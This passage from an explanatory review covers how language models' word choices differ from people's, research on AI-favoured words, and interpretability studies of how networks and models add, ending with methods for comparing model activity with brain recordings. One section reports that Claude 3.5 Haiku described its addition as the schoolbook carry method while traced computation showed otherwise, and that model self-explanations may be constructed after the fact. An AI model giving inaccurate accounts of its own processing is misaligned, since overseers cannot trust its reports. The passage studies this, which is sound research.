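The preference may also be too small to explain the overuse. A split of 52.4% to 47.6% gives odds of 1.10, which become about 2.6 under the ideal formula with β at 0.1. That is a substantial increase from a barely noticeable preference, but it is far below 84, and it applies to whole abstracts that differ in many words. A lower β or a stronger preference among professional raters could make up the difference. The experiment makes the explanation plausible but does not establish that feedback is the main cause.

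### Preferred words against written words

Whatever its cause, the change made the model's word choices less like those of human writers. Juzek and Ward compared Instruct's continuations with the real second halves of the abstracts. Of the 814 words that Instruct used significantly more often than the base model did, it used 813 significantly more often than the human authors did.

A model may not be able to match both the words people write and the words they prefer to read. If raters like *underscore* better than *show*, training on their choices will make the model use *underscore* more often than writers do. This brings the model closer to the raters' preferences but further from human writing, so a study that scores a chatbot only against human writing may count successful preference training as a failure.

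Llama wrote both texts in every pair, so the experiment tested only one side of this conflict and doesn't show whether participants would have liked the human abstracts less. Their choices may also depend on the task. Someone paid to skim unfamiliar abstracts may take a word such as *multifaceted* as a sign of quality but still find it irritating in an email.

Readers also differ in which words they prefer. Raters are often young and live in the Global South, while much of the criticism of *delve* came from the Global North. Some commentators have suggested that words like *delve* are more common in the raters' dialects of English, but Juzek and Ward note that follow-up work has not confirmed this. Preferences can also change once people associate a word with AI. When the higher-scoring version in a pair contained *nuanced*, participants chose it 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in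 the other pairs. The researchers noticed this difference only afterwards, so it needs a separate test.

### Old marker words and new ones in 2026

By August 2026, *delve* was no longer a good sign of AI writing. The Economist asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to write versions of its articles from AI-generated summaries, without searching the web (quoted on the blog Daring Fireball; Gruber, 2026). The comparison covered 1.2 million words. According to NDTV, the newer models used *delve* and *tapestry* less and favoured words such as *significant*, *increasingly* and *consequences*. They also tended to turn verbs into nouns, writing *expansion* where a person might write *expand*. The Economist concluded that AI writing becomes more like human prose with every update.

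The marketing agency Graphite reached a more mixed conclusion about two models released in September. Clubic's *Les textes de Claude Opus 5.5 sont plus humains* reports that, for each of 9,974 topics, the agency compared a human article from before ChatGPT with one by each model. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the models' word frequencies and people's (lower means closer) fell from 0.064 for Claude Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5. It rose from 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.109 for GPT-6 Astra.

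Graphite also scored how mannered the prose was, meaning how much it used metaphor and ornament in place of plain statements. On this measure Astra was closer to people. Its score was 1.2 times the human average, and that of Opus 5.5 was 1.6 times. Astra is thus further from people in its word frequencies and closer in its use of ornament, so it makes no sense to call either model the more human writer without naming the measure. (Claude Opus 5 assigned the scores for mannered prose without being told who had written each text. This doesn't rule out a bias towards styles like its own.)

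The agency defined a "tell" as any expression that a model used at least twice as often as people did. Opus 4 had 3,746 tells, Opus 5 had 2,666 and Opus 5.5 had 2,548. The most recent update reduced the total only slightly, but it changed which expressions were tells. Opus 5 used *is genuinely* 26 times as often as Opus 5.5 did. Opus 5.5 used *this matters* 116 times as often as people did, and *dependable* 23 times as often. Astra used *does not establish* 275 times as often as Opus 5.5 did.

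Some of the phrases that give away AI text probably come from the task the models were given. Inc. Russia lists *article explains what* and *this guide walks* among the phrases that only the models used. According to InternetUA's *Researchers Name New Words and Phrases That Can Give Away AI Text* (2026), Graphite had the models summarise the human articles and rewrite them. A model working from a summary has more reason to refer to "the article" than the original author did.

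The results also depend on which human texts are used for comparison. The Economist found that chatbots used fewer commas than the human writers in its study, while Graphite found that Opus 5.5 used commas more often than people do. These findings can both be right, because the studies tested different models and The Economist's prose is not typical of web articles.

Em dash use shows that removing a known marker of AI writing is not the same as matching how people write. Opus 5 used 2.92 em dashes per thousand words, and Opus 5.5 uses 0.015, less than 1% of the human rate in Graphite's collection. Readers had come to see the em dash as a sign of AI, so they may prefer a model that avoids it, even though using some would be closer to how people write.

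### Whether different models write alike

If developers train their models on similar text and similar preferences, the models could become more like each other as well as less like people. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that when 25 models were each asked 50 times to write a metaphor involving time, their answers formed only two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". The paper does not establish what caused the similarity.

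*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes the two clusters. The researchers repeated the test with 15 newer models and had another model label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. These shares total more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. Among the responses that the original researchers shared, which came from 43 models, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving.

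The correction makes the answers look more uniform in one respect, because one metaphor dominates instead of two. Of the 617 new answers that used a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river, so two of these answers drawn at random would both be about a river 72% of the time. But rarer metaphors already appear without any special instruction, which suggests that a better prompt could bring out more of them, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting did increase the diversity of answers. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

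Schaeffer and colleagues also question the study's wider evidence. The original researchers converted answers into vectors and treated a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, using answers to unrelated prompts for comparison. But any two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of same-prompt pairs expressing different ideas also exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Neither group collected metaphors from people, who might also compare time to a river very often.

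Models can share ideas and metaphors but still differ recognisably in wording. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU study shows large language models have distinctive styles* describes a program that used characteristic word choices to identify, with 97% accuracy, which of five models had written a text. Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* includes an example from the linguist Rudnicka, in which ChatGPT preferred *glucose* and Gemini preferred *blood sugar* in texts about diabetes.

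### When people adopt a model's words

All of these comparisons treat human writing as a fixed standard, but people now read and use a lot of chatbot text. Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked* charts a rise in words such as *delve*, *pivotal* and *tapestry* on English-language web pages. This doesn't show that people have changed their vocabulary, because models wrote some of the pages. Pew used a detection program to estimate that 10% of pages in a random sample from July 2026 had significant signs of AI authorship. The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026) puts the share at more than a third for pages published since ChatGPT's release.

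Unscripted speech is better evidence, because a speaker can't paste in a chatbot's sentence. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, expanded in 2026), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed 824,634 podcast episodes that a program had classified as spontaneous conversation. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they built a synthetic control, a mixture of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, weighted so that its frequency followed that of the favoured word before ChatGPT's release. The control's frequency after the release estimates how often the favoured word would have been used without ChatGPT.

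The share of science and technology episodes containing *delve* was 44% above the control between 13 and 18 months after the release, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 63%. The rise was 31% in business podcasts, while sports podcasts had a slight decline. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common and 8 less common, but only 13 of the increases and 2 of the decreases were statistically credible. When the researchers tried earlier dates in place of the real release, they found no such acceleration in the same words.

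*Delve* then fell back, and in the last six months of the data, to April 2026, it was 15% below the control in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in a sample from all categories. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once it was known as a sign of AI. Newer GPT models also used it less, so people may instead have encountered it less. *Boast*, *meticulous* and *showcase*, which attracted less attention, stayed above their controls.

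The researchers tested whether a chatbot alone can change people's word choices by having 496 people play a picture-guessing game with one. The chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, such as *mug* instead of *cup*. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used a word 58% of the time if the chatbot had used it and 23% of the time if the chatbot had used its synonym. Only 15 people noticed the pattern. People also adopt the words of human conversation partners to a similar degree. The experiment took place in one session, so it can't show whether the habit lasts a week.

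Zhivar Sourati and colleagues studied a more direct route, in which a model edits a person's writing. Nature Asia reports that they had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite thousands of human texts. The meaning mostly stayed the same, but the variation in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%. Computer models also became six percentage points less accurate, on average, at inferring the writers' personal characteristics. This kind of editing makes the published text more like the model's writing, even if the writer's own vocabulary doesn't change.

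By contrast, *People Are Not Starting to Write Like ChatGPT* (Belizovsky, 2026) reports that two Harvard students, Ori Shemer and Zak Vaneck, compared ten years of human writing online with ChatGPT's answers and found no sign that the two were converging. In a survey they ran beforehand, 88% of respondents had expected convergence. ChatGPT used about three times as many words of empathy as people did and wrote less about itself and its experiences.

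The three results can all be true because the studies had different designs. Yakura and colleagues tracked words that ChatGPT overuses and used a control to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Shemer and Vaneck looked at the style of online writing more broadly, where a 44% rise in a rare word such as *delve* would barely change the overall measure. Sourati and colleagues measured how a text changes when a model rewrites it, which doesn't show how many people publish such rewrites or whether their own habits change. The evidence supports a limited and partly temporary influence on some words, but not a general drift of human language towards ChatGPT's.

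Even a limited influence affects how researchers should read a score. Suppose a model uses *delve* ten times as often as people. If people start using it 44% more, the ratio falls from 10 to about 6.9, and the model appears more human although it hasn't changed. If people then avoid the word until their use is 35% below its original level, the ratio rises to about 15. Comparing models only with texts from before ChatGPT, as Nieth and colleagues and Graphite did, keeps the standard fixed, but over time it will increasingly measure how closely a model matches the way people used to write.

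## Why the same output can come from different processing

A model whose words matched people's perfectly might still arrive at them differently, because there is usually more than one way to do a task. Addition on a 12-hour clock is a simple example. Five hours after 9 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, and a device can reach that answer by at least three methods:

- It can look up the answer in a table that lists all 144 pairs of hours.
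- It can start at 9 and count on five times: 10, 11, 12, 1, 2.
- It can turn the hours into angles. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is 2 o'clock.

The methods give the same answer for all 144 pairs of whole hours on the clock face, so nobody can tell them apart by asking for those sums. They differ in how long they take, what happens when something breaks, and how they handle questions outside the table.

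| | Lookup table | Counting on | Adding angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | The same for every pair | Longer when the second number is larger | The same for every pair |
| Typical fault | A missing entry ruins one pair and no others | A counter that skips 12 makes every sum that counts past it an hour too late | A loose hand gives neighbouring hours |
| 9 + 17 | No entry | 2 | 2 |
| 9:30 + 5¼ hours | No entry | No answer | 2:45 |

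In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing such a system. The computational level covers what the system works out and why. Here, it works out which hour comes a given number of hours after another. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents the hours and what steps it takes. The implementation level covers the physical parts, such as gears, chips or neurons. The three methods are the same at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level, and each could run on gears or chips.

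In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input, and strongly equivalent if they also produce it by the same steps, built from the same basic operations. The lookup table and the counting device are only weakly equivalent on the 144 pairs.

Language models do not reach even weak equivalence with people, which would require agreement on every input and, for tasks without a correct answer, on the whole distribution of answers. On one set of sentences, Pythia's probabilities correlated at 0.49 with people's sentence completions. Inferring shared processing from such a score requires assuming that the agreement extends much further than anyone has measured and that the model and people arrive at it through the same steps.

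### Networks that learned to add in different ways

Trained networks can produce the same output through different processing. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add on a "clock" with 113 hours. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest, which suggests it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

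By then the network was adding angles. It turned each number into positions on several circles, combined the positions using rules from trigonometry, and scored each possible answer c by a weighted version of this sum:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), where wₖ = 2πk / 113

Each k stands for one circle, and a larger k spaces neighbouring numbers further apart. A cosine is largest when its angle is a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest score. On a 12-hour clock with one circle, 9 + 5 gives a score of 1 for 2 o'clock and 0.87 for 1 and 3 o'clock, a lead of only 0.13. Adding a second circle, on which neighbouring hours are 150° apart, increases the lead to 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied relied on five circles. Its performance fell to chance when they removed all five, and improved slightly when they removed the other circles instead.

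The network answered the training pairs correctly both before and after this change. A test made up only of those pairs would have missed that it had replaced memorised answers with a general method. The same difficulty arises with published word ratings, which a model may have seen in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes an explanation of grokking in which a memorising circuit and a generalising one compete, and the more efficient one wins. (A circuit is a group of components that carry out one job together.)

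In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained to add two numbers on a clock with 59 hours. They found two different methods in fully trained networks that gave the right answer every time. A standard transformer represented the numbers as angles on a circle and added the angles, which they call the Clock algorithm. A similar network whose attention weights could not vary used the Pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle.

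On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 12 and 2, 11 and 3, and 9 and 5 all add up to 2. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie towards 1 o'clock and that of the third towards 7 o'clock, so all three are on the straight line from 1 to 7. Pairs with a different sum have their midpoints on a different line, and the network can find the answer from the line. This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The pairs 3 and 9 and 2 and 8 have different sums, but both have their midpoint at the centre, where all the lines cross. The formula for the Pizza score contains an extra factor that reflects this weakness:

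Pizza score(c) = |cos(w(a − b) / 2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

For 9 and 5 the factor is 0.5, and for 9 and 3 it is 0, so every answer gets the same score.

The full Pizza network avoids these mistakes by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite each other on one circle are not opposite on the others. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but three circles, the Clock network was still right every time, while the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%. With one circle, it fell to 32.8%. Only about a third of the one-layer networks they trained arranged the numbers in circles, and the researchers did not work out in detail what the others did.

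Later work disputes how different the two methods are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders when divided by several other numbers. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also finds a common structure and shows mathematically that the Pizza layout is a flattened version of a more general one.

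So whether Clock and Pizza count as the same processing depends on how detailed the description is. A description broad enough to cover both can't predict that one of them has trouble with opposite numbers. A claim that a model and people process words alike therefore needs to specify the level of detail.

### How language models add

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, adds 36 and 59 along two routes at once. One route estimates the size of the answer, at around 92. The other works out the last digit. Its components respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and favour answers ending in 5, like an entry in a memorised addition table. Together, the two routes give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

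When asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but researchers who traced the computation found a different one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which credits the original tracing to Ameisen and colleagues (2025), found components for the last digit and the tens digit in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model too.

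The model's explanation of its answer also matches what a person might say. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model produces its explanation in a separate computation after giving the answer, and may construct a plausible account from the answer alone rather than from whatever led to it.

People's explanations can be wrong too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the problem to the choice-blindness experiments of Johansson and colleagues. In the best-known version, people chose between two photographs of faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Many did not notice and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Explanations can still be useful. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found evidence that models trained to explain their computations draw on privileged access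 to their own workings, but researchers still need an independent way to check those explanations.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, May 2026) examined how the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answers "What month is six months after August?", a question much like the clock problem. The model represents the months in a circle when it reads them, but it finds the answer by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14 and converting 14 into February, rather than by moving six months round the circle.

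The researchers showed this by copying part of the model's internal activity from one problem to another. After they copied the activity for "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14 or 114. Across all such tests, it gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. Copying also worked in the other direction. Activity from 6 + 8, copied into a month problem, led the model to answer *February*.

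The model's mistakes also fit this account. It answered 82% of the month questions correctly when the interval was a year or less, and most of its errors came when the answer ran past December. A mechanism that only turned a circle should have no special trouble at December, but one that has to convert 14 into 2 might. When the model got a question wrong, such as twenty months after October, copying its activity into an addition problem often produced the correct sum, in this case 30, which suggests that the mistake was often in the conversion rather than the addition.

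The addition does use circles, but they repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, among other intervals, and not every 12. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) notes that each of these parallel computations is ambiguous alone, but together they point to one answer. For example, 4, 14 and 24 all fall at the same point on a circle that repeats every 10 numbers. So how a model arranges the months does not establish how it uses them. This also matters when comparing models with brain recordings.

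### Turing's test and Block's lookup table

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The machine does well if judges can't reliably tell them apart, whatever goes on inside it. The game tests whether the machine's output matches a person's, and this is much harder than matching any word norm because the judge can ask anything.

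The philosopher Ned Block argued in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) that a machine could pass a conversational test of intelligence with a lookup table. Programmers would write down every sensible conversation up to a certain length, and the machine would find the conversation so far in this list and send the next line. It would talk as well as a person just by looking up replies, and any intelligence in those replies would be the programmers'. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

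The usual reply to Block is that his table of conversations could not be built. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 words. Even if only ten words made sense at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations of that length, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. This doesn't refute Block's argument, which only requires that the table be conceivable. But any real machine that converses well must use something far more compact than a list of conversations, so a good conversation is evidence against pure lookup.

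The reply fails for most of the word tasks that researchers use. A table of every answer in the English Small World of Words, with its share of the responses, would fit on a phone. A program that drew its answers from that table would match the human distribution for *beach* and every other cue, apart from chance variation. It would do better than any model in the published comparisons, though it would contain no other information about beaches. A good score on such norms therefore can't rule out that a language model works this way, although nobody thinks that language models do.

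### Affirming the consequent

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that inferring a shared mechanism from a good fit is a fallacy, called affirming the consequent. People often reason that if a model works like people, it will choose words like theirs, and that since it does choose such words, it must work like people. But a model could choose the same words through different processing, just as a street could be wet because someone washed it, not because it rained.

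If shared processing would produce the same words, then different words show that the processing is not shared. In practice, we can rarely be sure that shared processing would produce the same words, because a bad prompt can hide a similarity, just as a small test can exaggerate one. For example, the Gemma model that gave *lemon* a rating of 0.01 for taste may have answered a different question from the one intended.

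A match can still count as evidence without being proof. How much it counts depends on how likely it would have been without shared processing:

new odds = old odds × P(match | shared) / P(match | not shared)

Developers train language models to predict what people write, so a match on common words is likely whatever steps the model uses. Such a match is therefore weak evidence that the model and people share the relevant steps. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that they do, and that shared steps would produce a match 90% of the time. If other methods would produce a match 60% of the time, seeing one raises the chance only to about 14%. If other methods would produce a match 5% of the time, seeing one raises it to 67%. Matches on common words are closer to the first case.

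Because people and language models produce similar language, people may also make the reverse mistake of believing that human thinking works like a language model. Capraro (2026), who describes this belief in *LLMorphism*, accepts that people also predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned. The mistake is treating these partial similarities as a complete account of human thought.

A model can be informative about people without sharing their processing. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, distinguish explanations of how something could happen from explanations of how it actually happens. If a model trained only on text answers *beach* with *sand*, that shows a system can learn this association without touching sand. This counts against any theory that bodily experience is necessary for learning it, but it doesn't show that people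 learn it from text.

Suzuki and Sugawara argue that a model can explain how people process language only if it takes in the same kind of input as people, broadly predicts their behaviour, and has internal steps that correspond to those of the brain at a suitable level of detail. They argue that current models do not meet these requirements.

### Reasons to expect similar processing

Guest and Martin's objection is weaker when the match covers many different tasks. Each additional requirement rules out some of the ways a system could work. A clock that has to handle 9:30 plus five and a quarter hours can't rely on a table of whole hours. If it must also take as long as a person and make the same mistakes, fewer methods remain. Current language models do word association, give ratings, write and converse with a single set of parameters, so a task-specific trick is a less plausible explanation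 than it would be for a program that only did word association. Still, ruling out lookup tables leaves many other possible methods.

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even when one network learns from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis and suggested that it happens because the networks learn about the same world. If they are right, people might have similar representations too, since they live in that world.

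Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the central test on 204 pairs of models, using 1,024 images with captions. In each pair, a vision model received the images and a language model the captions. One measure takes an image's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model, and counts how many image-caption pairs appear in both sets. Unrelated models would share about 1% of neighbours (10 in 1,023). Other measures compare the arrangement of all the items at once.

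They found two reasons why scores can rise with model size even if nothing converges. Larger models use longer vectors, and some measures find similarity between long vectors even when they are random. Larger models also have more layers, which gives them more chances of a high score when researchers report only the best match among all pairs of layers. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images, and calculated the best match again many times. They took the threshold τ that shuffled data exceeded only about 5% of the time and rescaled each score:

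calibrated score = max[(score − τ) / (1 − τ), 0]

After correction, a score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.07. The correction weakened the link between a language model's capability and its overall similarity to vision models. On one widely used measure, centred kernel alignment, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

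How far different systems converge is not settled. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting for the choice of the best match among many layers can itself remove the trend in overall similarity, so wider convergence remains possible. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming and extends it to the human brain, but says there is no consensus on what the systems converge towards.

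*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and found that the similarity was concentrated in how they processed their input. It did not extend to how they reasoned from it. Untrained models with random parameters were more alike than trained ones, at 0.864 against 0.612 on centred kernel alignment. Part of the similarity must therefore come from the models' common design and not from what they learned about the world. (The exact numbers deserve some caution, because this measure is one of those that long vectors can inflate.)

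Convergence on near neighbours would help explain why GPT-4o's association network agreed with people's ratings of word similarity. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4o and people process words in the same steps. Llama represents the months in a circle and then answers by ordinary addition, and GPT-2 and Pythia reach closely matching word probabilities through layers that behave very differently. Most of this evidence also comes from comparisons between models, which share a design and much of their training text with each other but not with people.

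### Tests made for people

Schools infer understanding from a few exam answers, and this usually works. A child who correctly adds 9 + 5, 11 + 4 and 8 + 8 on a clock face can probably do the other sums, because children don't normally memorise just those three. A device that only looks up those three answers in a table would pass the same exam but fail every other question.

Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a short test is valid for people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of familiar ways, and the questions are chosen to catch those. The test is valid for a model only if the model's misunderstandings follow the same patterns. Otherwise, a pass may show only the appearance of understanding, which the researchers call a potemkin, after the fake villages that Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine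 the Great. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. It afterwards recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

People can also recite a definition and fail to apply it, so a single lapse does not show that a system understands nothing. The tested models are now old, and newer ones may well pass this particular test, but the condition for a valid test does not depend on the model's age. It also applies to word ratings. A psychologist can infer something about a person's experience from their high rating of *lemon* for taste, because people normally learn how lemons taste by eating them. GPT-4o gave almost the same number without ever having tasted one, so the number alone can't be evidence of the same thing in both cases.

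### Evidence that narrows the options

Many methods can produce the same answers to ordinary questions, so researchers need evidence that distinguishes between them. Errors are often more informative than correct answers. If two systems each get 90% of questions right for unrelated reasons, both should be wrong on about 1% of them. If both are wrong on 7%, the same questions are hard for both. If they also give the same wrong answers, a common method becomes more likely, though not certain, because some questions are hard for almost any method. Mistral's answer *input* to the cue *monkey*, an artefact of its prompt, suggests that its method differs from people's.

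New cases help tell the candidate methods apart if the methods would give different results. On the clock, 9 + 6 doesn't help because every method gives 3, but 9 + 17 separates the table from the other two. For word ratings, the unpublished scales that guard against contamination could also help, as could an invented word whose sound suggests a meaning.

Timing can distinguish counting from lookup, but it is hard to compare between people and transformers. A transformer passes every token through the same number of layers, so an easy word takes as many steps as a hard one. This is why reading researchers use surprisal, or the layer at which a prediction appears, in place of time. When a model writes out its reasoning, the length of the text could also be used. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) reports that one version of Olmo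 3 wrote disproportionately more as the numbers in an addition problem got longer. People also need more time to add longer numbers, but almost any step-by-step method would too.

Researchers can test a proposed explanation of how a system works by intervening, which means changing something inside the system and checking whether the output changes as expected. This can show that an explanation is wrong even if it looked well supported. Dalton trained simple classifiers to detect, from the internal activity of another version of Olmo 3, whether a column in an addition problem had received a carried 1. Their accuracy was well above chance. If the model used this information to produce its answer, then swapping it between two problems, one with a carry and one without, should change a single digit by one and leave the others unchanged.

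With one method of swapping, this happened in 1 of 64 pairs for an early version of the model and 8 of 64 for the final one. With another method, it never happened. The information was present, but the experiments did not show that the model relied on it in this way. Dalton says the carry may be spread across the model, or the swaps may have been made in the wrong place. He also notes that earlier studies of addition had not found a component where a change altered a digit and correctly updated the carry. So the circuits they describe may be only part of how a model adds.

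Researchers cannot replace a carried 1 in a person's head during addition, so to study how people process a problem, they have to combine evidence from errors, timing and new cases with recordings of brain activity and the effects of brain damage.

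## Comparing model activity with brain recordings

Researchers can play a story to a person, give the same story to a language model, and compare the person's brain activity with the vectors in the model's layers. They usually report the result as a brain alignment score, which measures how well the vectors predict the recorded brain activity or how similarly the two are organised.

The recording method partly determines what the score can show. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood flow in small blocks of brain tissue. It locates activity to within a few millimetres, but blood flow takes seconds to respond, so the responses to successive words blur together. Electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG) record electrical and magnetic signals from outside the head. They track activity to the millisecond but locate it poorly. Electrocorticography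 (ECoG) measures both timing and location precisely because surgeons put the electrodes directly on the brain. Researchers can use it only with patients who need the electrodes for medical reasons, usually to find where their epileptic seizures start.

### Encoding models

A layer of a language model has hundreds or thousands of numbers for each word, while an electrode has a single signal, so the two can't be compared directly. An encoding model connects them in four steps:

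1. Researchers record people's brain activity during a story and note when each word begins.
2. They run the transcript through a language model and save one layer's vector for each word.
3. Using most of the words, they find the weights that best turn the vectors into the recorded activity.
4. They apply these weights to the remaining words and correlate the predicted activity with the real activity.

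The third step is usually a ridge regression, which finds the weights W that minimise

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

X has a row of model values for each word, and Y has the brain activity for the same words. The first term is the prediction error. The second is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets how strong it is. With only one model value x and one brain signal y per word, the solution is

w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ)

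Suppose three words have model values of −1, 0 and 1 and brain activity of −2, 0 and 2. The weight is 4/2 = 2 without a penalty and 4/4 = 1 when λ is 2. Without a penalty, a regression with thousands of weights, one for each value in the model's vector, could fit the noise in the recording. Testing on held-out words also guards against this.

Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because brain recordings are noisy and people differ. The highest score that anyone could expect is called the noise ceiling. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, estimate it by predicting one person's brain activity from everyone else's and extrapolating to an infinite number of other people. They then divide the model's correlation by the ceiling:

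alignment = r / r(ceiling)

A correlation of 0.2 with a ceiling of 0.4 gives an alignment of 0.5, and so does a correlation of 0.05 with a ceiling of 0.1. A model can therefore have a respectable alignment score even if it predicts the recorded signal very weakly.

The weights can only scale, mix or drop the model's values, so a good score shows that the vectors already contain information related to the brain's response in a form that is easy to read out. It doesn't show that the language model uses this information, just as finding a carried 1 in Olmo 3's activity did not show that the model relied on it.

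### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Xu and colleagues applied to word ratings, needs no fitted weights. Here it correlates two tables, one of the differences between items in the model and one of the differences between the same items in the brain recordings:

RSA score = correlation of D_model(i, j) with D_brain(i, j) over all pairs i < j

D is the difference between items i and j, for example one minus the cosine between their vectors. Consider three sentences from the experiment by Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026), in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*:

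- A: The cameraman brought the equipment to the director.
- B: The director brought the cameraman to the equipment.
- C: The cameraman sold the equipment to the director.

A and B have the same words in different roles, while A and C differ in one word. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Pair | Brain | Model that goes by words | Model that tracks roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
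| A and C | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B and C | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.60 |

The model that tracks roles puts the three pairs in the same order as the brain, so its rank correlation is 1. The model that goes by words considers A and B almost identical, although they are quite different in the brain, and its correlation is −0.5. (With only three pairs, such values mean little. The real experiment had 108 sentences, which make 108 × 107 / 2 = 5,778 pairs.)

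RSA can compare systems that have nothing in common except the items, including graphs that have no vectors. Its weakness is that every value in a vector counts towards the distances. If a language model represents who did what to whom in a few values out of thousands, the distances will hardly reflect it, while an encoding model could give those few values large weights. A language model can therefore do well on one method and badly on the other.

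Researchers disagree about which method to trust. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave models random tokens in place of the text that people had read or heard, which should sharply lower any sensible score. Scores from centred kernel alignment, a measure related to RSA, were about as high for the random tokens as for the real text. Linear prediction distinguished the two better than RSA did, and the researchers consider both RSA and centred kernel alignment unsuitable for current language datasets. Fodor and colleagues chose RSA so they could compare language models with graphs, and they wrote their own sentences to control what the distances could reflect.

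### Deeper layers and later brain activity

If a language model and the brain process a word in a similar order, the model's early layers should match the brain's early response to the word, and the model's deeper layers should match the later response. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, using ECoG recordings from nine epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. Seven of them had electrodes in the regions of interest.

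The main analysis used GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The researchers fitted a separate encoding model for each electrode, each layer and each of 161 moments, from two seconds before a word began to two seconds after. They found the moment when each layer best predicted brain activity. In the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes part of Broca's area, this moment generally came later for deeper layers. The correlation between layer number and the moment of best prediction was 0.85 for the 1,709 words that GPT-2 XL had predicted correctly. The researchers also found this pattern for words GPT-2 XL had not predicted, and with Llama 2.

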